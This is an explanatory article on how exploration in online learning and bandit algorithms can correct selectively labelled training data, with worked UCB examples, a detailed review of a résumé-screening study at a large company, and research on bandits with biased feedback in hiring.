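# Can exploration correct biased training data? Online learning, rare features and decisions made in sequence

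## How past choices bias the data, and what exploration adds

In machine learning, exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from its outcome. It matters most where an organisation trains a model on its own past decisions. A bank has repayment data for the people it lent to and an employer has performance reviews for the people it hired, but neither has such data on the people it turned away. A model fitted to this historical record is based on few cases of some kinds and none of others, yet it still produces a score for every new case.

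A system that keeps making decisions can also keep collecting outcomes, and it can deliberately choose options about which it has little data. Researchers have tried this in settings from résumé screening at a large company to the training of language models, hoping to get less biased models than historical data alone would produce. That hope combines three claims: exploration selects different options, makes the model's estimates more accurate, and improves results, meaning more repaid loans or better hires. Exploration can change which options are selected without making the estimates more accurate, and it can do both without improving results.

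### Selective labels

A "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called data selectively labelled when the recorded outcomes result from earlier human choices. In their example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial, and no one can observe whether the defendant returns for the court date unless the defendant is released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that release also depends on money. The judge sets an amount, and a defendant who doesn't pay it is detained, so no one can observe the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are meant to predict.

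Doctors order a definitive test for only some patients. Statisticians have studied the resulting distortion as verification bias since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) lists many other fields with the same structure, including insurance, welfare services, tax auditing and wildlife protection.

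D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its small-loan decisions. The model was easy to check where it was stricter than the company's loan officers, because they had approved those loans and the files held the repayment histories. If the model would have approved an application that an officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment history. A lender's record can therefore show that the lender should have refused more people, but hardly ever that it should have accepted more.

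A method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction partly gets around this problem. Decision-makers differ in leniency, so an analyst can start from the cases that the most lenient ones accepted, let the model refuse some of those, and compare the failures among the remaining cases with the failures among cases that stricter humans accepted. The method can only test additional refusals, because cases that even the most lenient decision-makers refused have no outcomes to compare.

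A model still scores the refused cases, but it does so by extrapolation, "which will not necessarily be correct" (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). How it extrapolates depends on the type of model. Suppose three of a lender's 50,000 past borrowers were beekeepers. A regression with the usual penalty on large coefficients will set the coefficient for beekeeping close to zero, so the next beekeeper gets about the same score as an otherwise similar person. A decision tree is unlikely to split on three cases, so it will group beekeepers with people who share their other features. Either estimate may be accurate, but three cases can hardly confirm it, and the error can go in either direction. If loan officers approved only beekeepers with spotless accounts, a model without the account data will overestimate the next beekeeper's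 chance of repaying. If all three happened to default, a model with a weaker penalty will underestimate it.

### Five sources of error

Predictions for rare or refused cases go wrong for several reasons, and new data help much more with some of these than with others.

The simplest problem is *thin coverage*. Coverage is how well the data represent the options and situations the model will have to judge. Where it is thin, chance dominates the estimates. If the true success rate is 20 percent, an estimate from 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 14 points for an estimate from 8 cases.

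Even a very long record would leave a second problem, *selection on things the record does not show*. A doctor can see that a patient is in pain and order a test for that reason, while the database holds only age and medical history. Tested and untested patients with identical entries then differ in their real risk. Balachandar and colleagues studied 54,746 women under 45 in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51 percent had a mammogram within ten years, and 3 percent of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The overall rate would be about 1.5 percent if none of the untested women had cancer, and just over 50 percent if all of them did. The test results alone cannot narrow that range, so the researchers used published incidence figures, which put the overall rate at 2 percent. That implies a rate of roughly 1 percent among the untested women, a third of what one would get by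 assuming they had the same rate as the tested women.

Without outside information of that sort, an analyst has to make assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers only by assuming that selection depended on nothing but the recorded features and chance, and that every kind of case had some real probability of being selected. An exploring system chooses cases by their recorded features and, if its designers wish, a random number, so it can make both assumptions true of its new data but not of the old record.

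*Label bias* is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and what one wants to know. Courts, for example, want to predict crime but have data on arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same arrest record there. Yet a model trained on arrests that takes the neighbourhood into account will predict, correctly, that this person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood therefore improves the model's predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

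The same gap can be very large in practice. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used program that picked patients for extra help by predicting their health-care costs. Because access to care is unequal, costs understate illness in Black patients, who were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Exploration does not correct this kind of error if the system keeps recording costs, or arrests, as the outcome.

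Error can also come from *a model of the wrong form*. If a model adds up points for each feature, but two features matter only in combination, no amount of data will let it fit the true relationship. Common cases dominate the fit, so the error tends to be largest for rare combinations. This is a particular problem for exploration because the usual formulas for a model's uncertainty assume that its form is correct. The estimated uncertainty therefore shrinks as data arrive, but the error remains.

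Finally, conditions may have changed since the data was recorded. A repayment rate measured over 1,000 loans before a recession is a precise estimate of a rate that no longer holds. An exploration bonus that depends only on the number of past cases will be small for these loans, when the lender needs a large one to learn the new rate.

### Learning from a fixed record, from best guesses and from trials

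In offline learning, an organisation fits a model to a fixed dataset and uses it without further updates. In online learning, it updates the model as the outcomes of the model's decisions arrive. Online learning is greedy if the system always picks the option with the best current estimate, and exploring if it sometimes picks another option to gain information. Greedy learning gathers new data only where its estimates are already high, so it can leave the problem of selective labels uncorrected.

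Theorists study this as the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the subject to a 1933 paper by Thompson. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees features of the case or the options before choosing. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a doctor as their running example. In each round the doctor reads a patient's history and vital signs, picks a treatment and observes how the patient responds. The doctor never learns how that patient would have done on another treatment. In ordinary supervised learning, every training example arrives with its answer, and the learner's choices don't affect which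 examples arrive.

The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. Write $f(a)$ for the true average reward of option $a$, $a^*$ for the best option and $a_t$ for the choice in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ f(a^*) - f(a_t) \right].$$

A learner stuck on a worse option loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. For a learner that homes in on the best option, the average loss per round falls towards zero. (Regret counts reward only. A learner can have low regret and still hold poor estimates of the options it dropped early.)

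Epsilon-greedy is a crude way to explore. With a small probability ε the learner picks an option at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the best estimate. Every option keeps getting trials, so no estimate stays wrong for lack of data, but the learner also keeps trying plainly bad options. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that regret still grows linearly when ε is constant. Foster and Rakhlin show that regret grows only as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the designer makes ε smaller as the length of the run, $T$, increases.

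Random choice also lets an analyst calculate averages that are correct in expectation. The system sets the probability of each choice, so the analyst can later weight every observed outcome by the inverse of that probability (propensity weighting). This works only if every option had some chance of selection, because an option with no chance has no observed outcomes to weight.

An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule targets its exploration better. It adds a bonus to each option's estimate that grows with the uncertainty about that option, then picks the option with the highest sum. Either the option is as good as the sum suggested and the learner gains, or the trial produces data that lower the sum. Foster and Rakhlin use this idea to prove a regret bound. As long as every true rate lies inside its confidence interval, the loss in a round cannot exceed the width of the chosen option's interval,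 and each trial of an option narrows its interval. Adding up the widths gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ options over $T$ rounds, again up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. It does this by drawing one value for each option from the current posterior distribution and choosing the option with the highest draw. Draws for options with little data vary widely, so those options are sometimes chosen. Thompson sampling and UCB both achieve close to the lowest possible regret, which is why *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) uses them as its baselines.

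### No successes in eight tries

Suppose option A has succeeded in 200 of 1,000 past cases, and option B in none of 8. B is the better option, with a true success rate of 25 percent, but nobody knows this. The chance that such an option fails eight times in a row is $0.75^8$, or about 10 percent.

A model fitted once to this record chooses A. A greedy learner also chooses A and never switches, because its estimate for A stays around 20 percent, its estimate for B stays at zero, and further cases of A carry no information about B. This error loses about 5 successes in every 100 cases. The greedy learner would also drop B after one success in eight, when its estimate would be 12.5 percent. The chance of one success or none is about 37 percent. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) describes the same problem after a single trial, and Foster and Rakhlin give an example in which one option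 always gives a reward of ½ and another gives 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing. After one try of each, a greedy learner settles permanently on the worse option with probability ¼.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If B had started with a lucky streak, the greedy learner would have chosen it, and ordinary results would soon have pulled the estimate down. The errors that last under greedy learning are therefore underestimates, and options with few past cases are the likeliest victims. (Theorists have proved a good deal about when greedy learning stays stuck and when it escapes.)

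Now take UCB1, a version of UCB that Auer and colleagues published in 2002. It scores each option by its mean plus $\sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$, where $n$ is the number of trials of that option and $t$ the number of trials of all options together. Here $t$ is 1,008, so $2 \ln t$ is about 13.8. A scores 0.20 + √(13.8/1,000), or about 0.32. B scores 0 + √(13.8/8), or about 1.31. No success rate can be 131 percent, of course; the index serves only to rank the options, and it ranks B first by a long way. If B then succeeds in a quarter of its new trials, the figures develop like this:

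| Trials of B | B's mean | B's bonus | B's index | A's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

B's bonus shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of its number of trials, so B's index comes to depend mostly on its mean. Meanwhile, the logarithmic term slowly raises A's bonus. After around 2,600 trials of B, A's index overtakes B's and the rule tries A again.

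The randomised rules would correct B's low average more gradually. Epsilon-greedy with ε at 10 percent sends one case in twenty to B. B needs about 32 more trials at its true success rate for its average to catch up with A's, which takes about 640 cases in all. Thompson sampling, if it starts with every success rate equally likely, initially sends B about 13 percent of cases.

Exploration worked well here because B was good. Had B's true rate been 5 percent, UCB1 would have behaved the same way at first, then tried B about 185 more times before B's index dropped below A's. Its estimate for B would have become more accurate, but it would have had about 28 fewer successes than a greedy learner that ignored B.

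### Which uncertainty a bonus should follow

The outcome of the next case of option A is uncertain for two reasons. First, one in five cases succeeds, and the features can't be used to predict which. This is irreducible noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains however many cases the system collects. Second, A's success rate is known only to within about a percentage point either way, and more cases would narrow that range. This is reducible uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, and it is very large for option B.

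An exploration bonus should track only the reducible part of the uncertainty, because trials can't remove the rest. Suppose option C succeeds 15 percent of the time, for a reward of 1, and option D always gives a reward of 0.20. C's outcomes have a standard deviation of about 0.36. If the bonus equaled that standard deviation, C would score 0.51 against D's 0.20, and the learner would choose C. The trial wouldn't change the standard deviation, so the learner would keep choosing C forever, losing an average of 0.05 per round. UCB1 avoids this because its bonus has the number of trials in the denominator.

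Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model and the context. For example, if repayment depends heavily on whether a borrower has a second income, some defaults look like noise until the lender records second incomes. The lender can then learn to predict those defaults, though it needs more data to fit the larger model.

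It also matters where the new data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case where every training example lies in one region, and the labels there are coin flips. In a second region, which has no training examples, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A million more examples from the first region would leave the label in the second a fifty-fifty guess, while a single example from the second would settle it. Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but in this case only data from the second region would remove it.

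Young also analyzes the case where the region is rare rather than missing. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the region's share of the incoming data. If one case in 10,000 has the rare feature, a thousand more ordinary cases add almost no information about it. Greedy learning collects no cases from an option it has rejected, so uncertainty about that option never falls, even though more data could reduce it.

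UCB1 can calculate its bonus by counting trials. A neural network with thousands of input features seldom receives the same input twice, so counts are of little use. A common substitute is to train several copies of the network from different random starting points and base the bonus on their disagreement, which is taken as a measure of reducible uncertainty. Young proves that this can fail in two ways. Under some kinds of training, the copies converge on the same answer while the real uncertainty remains, so the bonus vanishes too early. Under others, the size of the disagreement depends on how widely the engineer spread the starting points, so the bonus can make the system try options it can learn nothing from.

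## Résumé screening at a large company

Counting past cases doesn't work for résumés either, because almost every applicant has a different combination of degrees, jobs and skills. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) instead gave a model a bonus based on how unusual an application is. They replayed a large American company's job applications to see whom the model would have invited to interview. It gave 24.3 percent of its interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, compared with 4.2 percent for a greedy model with the same starting estimates, although nobody had programmed it to increase diversity. It is much harder to tell from the study whether exploration also made the model more accurate or led to better hires.

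### The applications and the two models

The Fortune 500 company was hiring for jobs in data science and in business and financial analysis. Each opening drew about 200 applications. Recruiters decided whom to interview from the online application alone and rejected about 95 percent of applicants. Roughly one interview in ten led to a hire. After excluding campus recruiting, temporary jobs, duplicates and cancelled postings, Li and colleagues had 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of the applicants but under 5 percent of the hires.

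The models predict whether the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them, where a hire requires both an offer and an acceptance. The company knows this outcome only for people it interviewed, so Li and colleagues trained the models on the 2,617 interviewees among the 48,719 applicants from 2016 and 2017. They note that developers of screening software often get around the missing outcomes by training a model to predict the recruiter's decision, or by counting everyone without an interview as a failure. Both methods give every applicant a label, but the label reflects what recruiters thought of applicants rather than how they would have done.

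Both models are logistic regressions on 106 features, including degrees, work history, type of job, race and gender. Given one interviewee whom the company hired and one whom it didn't, the starting model scores the hire higher 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

From the 39,947 applications received between January 2018 and April 2019, each model chose as many interviewees per month as the recruiters had. One model was greedy, which the paper calls "supervised learning", and the other used UCB. After every 100 applications, the researchers added the available outcomes of each model's picks to its data and refitted it. Since both models began with the same estimates, any difference between their first picks comes from UCB's bonus.

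### A bonus for unusual résumés

Write $x$ for an applicant's features, coded as numbers, and $\bar{x}$ for the average over the training cases. The bonus is

$$B(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^\top V^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}, \qquad V = \sum_{j} (x_j-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})^\top,$$

and the applicant's score is the estimated chance of a hire plus $1.96 \times B(x)$. The matrix $V$ records how much the features vary among the training cases, separately and together. An applicant earns a large bonus by differing from the average in ways that few of the training cases do.

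Suppose there is a single yes/no feature, and 5 percent of the 2,617 interviewees, or about 131 people, have it. Then $\bar{x}$ is 0.05 and $V$ is 2,617 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 124, with a square root of 11.15. An applicant with the feature is 0.95 from the average and gets a bonus of 0.95/11.15, or about 0.085. An applicant without it is 0.05 from the average and gets about 0.0045. Multiplied by 1.96, the bonuses are 0.167 and 0.009, so an applicant with the feature can outrank one without it whose estimated chance is almost 16 percentage points higher. As in UCB1, the bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

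Race is only one of many features in this formula. Black applicants made up about 5 percent of the people whom recruiters interviewed in 2018 and 2019, so the example fits them fairly well, but it would fit any feature that is equally rare among interviewees. About 4 percent of all applicants had served in the military, and about 5 percent had studied in Europe. Only 0.5 percent had an associate degree, a two-year college qualification. An applicant with a feature that rare among interviewees would get a bonus of 0.28 before the multiplier. The squared bonuses of unrelated features add up, so an applicant with two separate 5-percent features gets about 0.12. The formula doesn't use hiring outcomes, so noisy outcomes can't inflate the bonus.

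The real bonuses were probably larger than in the example, because Li and colleagues trained their models on random subsamples in which half the cases were hires. They did this because only about 9 percent of interviewees were hired, and a model could be right 91 percent of the time by predicting failure for everyone. A balanced subsample has around 470 cases, which would raise the bonus for the 5-percent feature from 0.085 to 0.20. Training on such a sample also raises the models' estimates, which then centre on 50 percent instead of 10, so comparing a bonus of 0.167 with the company's actual hiring rate would be misleading.

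### Whom the models would have interviewed

Recruiters gave 9.4 percent of their interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. The greedy model would have cut that to 4.2 percent, and the UCB model would have raised it to 24.3 percent, nearly twice their 13.3 percent share of applicants in the period. For Black applicants alone, the figures were about 5 percent under the recruiters, 1.5 percent under the greedy model and 16 percent under UCB. Almost all the extra interviews under UCB would have come from Asian applicants, whose share fell from 57 to 43 percent. Most applicants were Asian, so UCB gave hardly any bonus for being Asian. The White share stayed at about a third.

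On average, Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses than others. But the model selects fewer than 6 percent of applicants for interviews, and near the top of a ranking, a small upward shift in one group's scores can multiply that group's share of those selected.

Women's share of interviews rose even without exploration. It was 34 percent with the recruiters, 38 percent with the UCB model and 41 percent with the greedy model. Women made up a third of applicants, too many to receive much of an exploration bonus, and enough of them evidently already had good estimates from the historical data.

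### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The company has demographic data for all its applicants, so the researchers could count each model's picks by group. To judge the quality of the picks, they had to deal with missing outcomes for applicants the recruiters had rejected, which they did in three ways.

The simplest comparison used only the 2,275 people whom recruiters interviewed in 2018 and 2019, and ranked them by each model's score. Li and colleagues also ranked them with another model, which predicts whom recruiters would pick. Applicants with higher greedy or UCB scores were more likely to be hired, while those the recruiter model ranked highest were slightly less likely. The published figures imply that about 20 percent of the top quarter by UCB score and about 18 percent of the top quarter by greedy score were hired, compared with 10 percent of all interviewees. These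 outcomes are real, but the comparison may be unfair to the recruiters. If they had already rejected the weakest applicants, their most useful work would not show up among the interviewees.

Propensity weighting extends the comparison to the whole applicant pool. If recruiters interview 5 percent of applicants with a certain profile, each interviewee with that profile stands in for 20 applicants. Write $p(x)$ for the estimated probability that recruiters interview someone with features $x$, and $n$ for the number of people a model picks. The share of its picks whom the company would hire, which Li and colleagues call the hiring yield, is then approximately

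$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \frac{Y_i}{p(x_i)},$$

where the sum covers the people whom both the model and the recruiters chose, and $Y_i$ is 1 for a hire and 0 otherwise. This gives a yield of 32 percent for the greedy model and 27 percent for UCB, compared with 10 percent for the recruiters' actual choices.

The weighting is valid only if the recorded features capture everything relevant that recruiters used. That is more plausible here than in medicine, where a doctor sees the patient, because recruiters saw only the online application. But the application included some details the models lacked, such as a university's name rather than just its rank and region. The estimates also depend on few people, because the company made only about 230 hires from these interviews, and only those a model also picked count toward its yield. A few hires with unusual profiles, and therefore large weights,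 could noticeably change the estimate.

Finally, Li and colleagues compared strict and lenient recruiters, who were assigned applications at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot talent that wasn't recorded in the data, the strict ones should have sent stronger applicants to interview. Their interviewees did no better than those of lenient recruiters, which supports the assumption behind the weighting.

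The same lottery can be used to estimate how borderline applicants, those whom a lenient recruiter would interview but a strict one would not, would do. Among borderline applicants in the upper half of UCB scores, 8.5 percent were hired, compared with 6.3 percent in the lower half. For the greedy model, the rates were 8.5 percent and 5.6 percent. Both gaps are in the expected direction, but each has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so either could be due to chance. The two models differed more clearly on race. Black and Hispanic people made up 9.8 percent of the borderline applicants with high UCB scores, but only 4.5 percent of those with high greedy scores.

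All three methods suggest that the company would do better to follow either model than its recruiters, but the size of the gain is uncertain, and the figures near 30 percent depend on the weighting. The results don't show that exploration improved hiring. UCB came out slightly ahead of the greedy model among actual interviewees but 5 points behind it after weighting, which the researchers suggest may be because UCB tried weaker candidates. When they retrained both models to predict offers, whether or not the applicant accepted, the pattern was much the same. UCB gave about 15 percent of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, and the greedy model gave them less than 2 percent.

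### Blinding and quotas

A model that uses race as a feature can give applicants exploration bonuses partly for their race, and US employment law restricts treating applicants differently on that basis. Li and colleagues therefore also ran a "blinded" UCB model without race, ethnicity or gender. Another alternative they tried was a quota that required the greedy model's picks to match the make-up of the applicant pool.

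| | Black and Hispanic | White | Asian | Estimated hiring yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13% | 29% | 58% | – |
| Recruiters | 9% | 34% | 57% | 10% |
| Greedy | 4% | 40% | 56% | 32% |
| UCB | 24% | 33% | 43% | 27% |
| Blinded UCB | 14% | 23% | 63% | slightly below UCB |
| Greedy with quota | 19% | 24% | 58% | about 10% |

Blinding removed about two-thirds of the gain for Black and Hispanic applicants, though their share was still higher than under the recruiters. The places went to Asian applicants, whose share rose from 43 to 63 percent. In the original model they shared a very common feature, which held their bonuses down. Once the model could no longer use it, their less common schools and employers stood out. Blinding also changed the estimates, because the original model had given Asian applicants less credit than others for attending a highly ranked school, and the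 blinded one had to give everyone the same credit. Which applicants exploration favours therefore depends heavily on which features the designers include, since those features determine who counts as unusual.

With the quota, the greedy model's estimated yield fell to about 10 percent, no better than the recruiters'. Li and colleagues attribute this to timing. They applied the quota within every batch of 100 applications, and each batch had fewer than six interview slots. About one slot per batch had to go to a Black or Hispanic applicant, however strong or weak the candidates in that batch were. UCB chose more Black and Hispanic applicants overall, but the number could vary from batch to batch.

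A quota over a whole year would restrict the choice of applicants less, so this is a harsh test of quotas. The size of the drop is also puzzling. Black and Hispanic applicants received 19 percent of the interviews under the quota. If the other 81 percent had kept the greedy model's yield of 32 percent, the overall yield would have been about 26 percent even if the company had hired none of the Black and Hispanic interviewees. Something else must have lowered the yield, perhaps changes among the other picks or noise in the weights. The result is weak evidence that exploration works better than a quota.

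### Different picks, but no visible learning

The UCB model mostly couldn't learn from its unusual picks, as an exploring system should, because when it chose someone whom recruiters had rejected, there was no interview and so no outcome to add to its data. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that picks 50 theatre graduates, of whom recruiters had interviewed only five. The model's uncertainty falls as if it had picked only five, so it keeps picking theatre graduates for longer than a live system would. If the recruiters had chosen the best five using information that wasn't in the data, the model would overestimate the rest.

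UCB would have interviewed about 550 Black and Hispanic applicants in the analysis period, while the recruiters interviewed about 210, so at least 340 of the model's picks were not interviewed and produced no data. For Black applicants, who made up about 5 percent of interviewees, the recruiters' interviews could at most have raised the number of cases from about 130 to 240, which would have cut the bonus by only about a quarter. In a live system the bonuses would have shrunk faster, so the 24.3 percent may overstate how many Black and Hispanic applicants it would have interviewed over the 16 months, unless good results had raised the model's estimates for them.

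Li and colleagues report that they saw no sign of either model learning during the period. The Black and Hispanic share of UCB's picks showed no downward trend, which they think suggests that these applicants did well enough in interviews to keep the model's estimates for them from falling. The share would look much the same if too few outcomes had arrived to change the estimates. The estimated yields of the two models were statistically indistinguishable throughout and almost equal at the end.

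The study therefore shows that the exploration bonus would have changed who was selected. It does not show that exploration made the estimates more accurate. It suggests that a model would have improved results, but the greedy model achieved that improvement without exploring.

Li and colleagues simulated hiring outcomes for the real applicants to observe how the models learn. In each run, one group's chance of being hired rose steadily during 2018, from its real average to 100 percent, while the other groups' chances stayed constant. Every applicant had a simulated outcome, so the models could learn from everyone they picked. At successive dates in 2018, each model scored the same people, the applicants of early 2019, so any change in its picks came from the model rather than the applicant pool.

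When Black applicants were the group that improved, UCB quickly gave them more interviews. At first this was due to the bonus, because the model's estimates alone would have selected fewer of them. As successes came in, the estimates rose until they alone would have selected more Black applicants than the model did, since the bonus was now also sending interviews to other people. By the end of the year, nearly everyone it selected was Black. The greedy model made the same shift much later because it had begun by interviewing hardly any Black applicants, so it had few chances to observe that they were now succeeding.

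The advantage was smaller for Hispanic applicants, whom the greedy model interviewed more often from the start. When White or Asian applicants improved, the greedy model learned quickly because it was already interviewing many of them. UCB's estimates also rose quickly, but it acted on them more slowly because it kept exploring the rarer groups. In further runs where a group got worse, UCB sharply reduced its Black and Hispanic picks but still interviewed a few, whereas a quota would have kept their number fixed.

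The simulation shows that the mechanism works on realistic applications. But no real group of applicants goes from mostly failing interviews to always passing them within a year, so the simulation can't show how much a real employer would gain from exploration.

A live trial could, and large randomised trials in hiring are feasible. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two, and found that AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12 percent. Their trial did not test exploration. By May 2026, IDEAS, an index of economics research, listed about two dozen works that cite *Hiring as Exploration*. Judging by their titles, none was a replication or a live trial of exploration in hiring. Li and colleagues point out that even a successful trial at one company might not generalise to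 a whole industry. A single employer gains by finding good people its rivals overlook, but if every employer explored, they would have to compete for those people.

### When the interviewers are biased

The models learn to predict whom the company hires, which depends on its managers' judgement. After the interviews, the team grades each candidate on technical skills, communication and "cultural fit", and then votes on an offer. If managers underrate a group, the labels are biased, and exploration only collects more biased labels. Suppose 20 percent of a group's interviewees would do the job well but managers hire only 12 percent. After 1,000 more interviews, the model's estimate will be close to 12 percent, with a standard error of about one point. It will predict the managers' decisions accurately but understate the group's ability. Once the exploration bonus has shrunk, the model will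 pass over the group on the basis of a more precise but still biased estimate. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and present their results as a test of whether a model can improve the company's decisions by the company's own standards.

Job performance would be a better guide, but there was little data on it. Among hires in the analysis period, 180 had performance ratings and 233 had promotion records. Those whom recruiters had been most likely to pick were less likely to get a top rating, and those with higher UCB scores were more likely to be promoted, but most of the other correlations were weak. Ratings and promotions also have the same problems as the hiring outcomes, because they exist only for people the company hired and are decided by managers.

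Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, build the bias into the bandit problem itself. In their model, the reward that the learner observes for a member of the disadvantaged group is

$$r = \beta \cdot x + \psi \cdot x + \text{noise},$$

where $\beta \cdot x$ is the person's true value and $\psi \cdot x$ is a bias that applies to the whole group. For everyone else $\psi$ is zero. One of their examples is an employer that learns from biased interviews, while true performance becomes clear only after a year on the job. They measure regret by the true values, which the learner never observes.

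Ordinary UCB does badly by this measure. In *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, an earlier version of the paper, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019) simulated ten options, five from the disadvantaged group. The larger the bias, the less often ordinary UCB picked from that group and the more true reward it lost. Their algorithm estimates how each group's observed rewards depend on the features. For each member of the disadvantaged group, it subtracts the reward typical of that group and adds the reward typical of the other, so it ranks people by how far they exceed what is normal for their own group. It also picks at random with a probability that falls over time, and its true regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. In the simulation, it soon chose from the disadvantaged group about half the time, in line with the group's share of the options.

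This works because Schumann and colleagues assume that the groups are equally good on average. The observed rewards can't confirm that assumption, since a real difference between groups looks the same as one caused by bias. If there is a real difference, the algorithm will remove it too and make worse choices. The researchers also tried the method on household incomes in the Philippines and on risk scores from the American criminal justice system. They could show that it picked more evenly across groups in those datasets, but not that it picked better, because nobody has the unbiased values.

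Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, assume instead that true value depends on a person's qualifications, not their group. Groups may then differ on average, but equally qualified people must be equally good, so any remaining gap between their evaluations measures the bias. The worst-case regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for ordinary bandits. Having to estimate the bias can therefore make regret grow faster, though Gaucher and colleagues also identify cases in which the problem is no harder than the unbiased one.

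Hiring decisions can change the bias in later ratings. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, study hiring committees whose members favour people like themselves, where each new hire joins the committee. In the simplest version, a candidate's average rating is their group's true value multiplied by the group's share of the committee. Suppose the better group has a true value of 0.6 and 10 committee members, while the weaker group has a true value of 0.4 and 100 members. Their average ratings are then about 0.05 and 0.36. A UCB rule tends to hire from the weaker group, which increases that group's share of the committee and raises its ratings further. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB's regret can grow linearly. In their simulations, UCB sometimes settled on the weaker group even when the committee had initially favoured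 the better one.

They show that hiring from each group in turn solves the problem, and that no method can do much better. Equal turns gradually even out the groups' shares of the committee. Once the shares are equal, the ratings in the example would be 0.3 and 0.2, which is the right order, and the employer can safely stop hiring from the weaker group. The guarantee needs a long enough run of hires and a starting committee that isn't too lopsided. Unlike the method of Schumann and colleagues, it doesn't require the groups to be equally good, but every group must benefit in the same way from being well represented on the committee. If interviewers of all backgrounds underrate the same group, equal turns will even out the committee without removing the bias from its ratings.

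## When learning from one's own choices gets stuck

In the résumé simulations, the greedy model eventually shifted towards Black applicants after they improved, but slowly, because it had interviewed so few of them. A greedy learner can take far longer than that to correct an early mistake, or never correct it. The outcome depends on how often the learner still tries the neglected option, and theorists have worked out much of this relationship.

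### A few unlucky hires

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a labour market without prejudice. A series of $N$ firms hire one worker each. Every opening attracts some candidates from a majority group and some from a minority. The firm sees each candidate's characteristics, such as exam results, but observes the skill only of the person it hires. The skill of candidate $i$ from group $g$ is

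$$y_i = x_i \cdot \theta_g + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $x_i$ stands for the characteristics, $\theta_g$ for the weight that each of them carries in that group, and $\varepsilon_i$ for luck that nobody can predict. The firms don't know the weights, so they estimate them from everyone's past hires. They do this separately for each group, because the same exam result or reference letter may mean different things in different groups. Each firm then hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. This is greedy learning spread over many employers, and none of them has a reason to experiment, since later firms would get most of the benefit.

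The two groups have the same distribution of characteristics and the same true weights, so any lasting difference in hiring comes from the learning process.

To see how a difference could arise, suppose the only characteristic is a test score with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the true weight is 1, and luck also has a standard deviation of 2. Firms have so far hired two minority workers, both with a score of 3. Their expected skill is 3, but both turn out to have a skill of 1. Luck this bad or worse has a probability of about 8 percent. The regression in Komiyama and Noda's model, which pulls estimates slightly towards zero, then gives the minority a weight of about 0.3. A minority candidate with an excellent score of 6 therefore has a predicted skill of 1.9, well below that of an average majority candidate.

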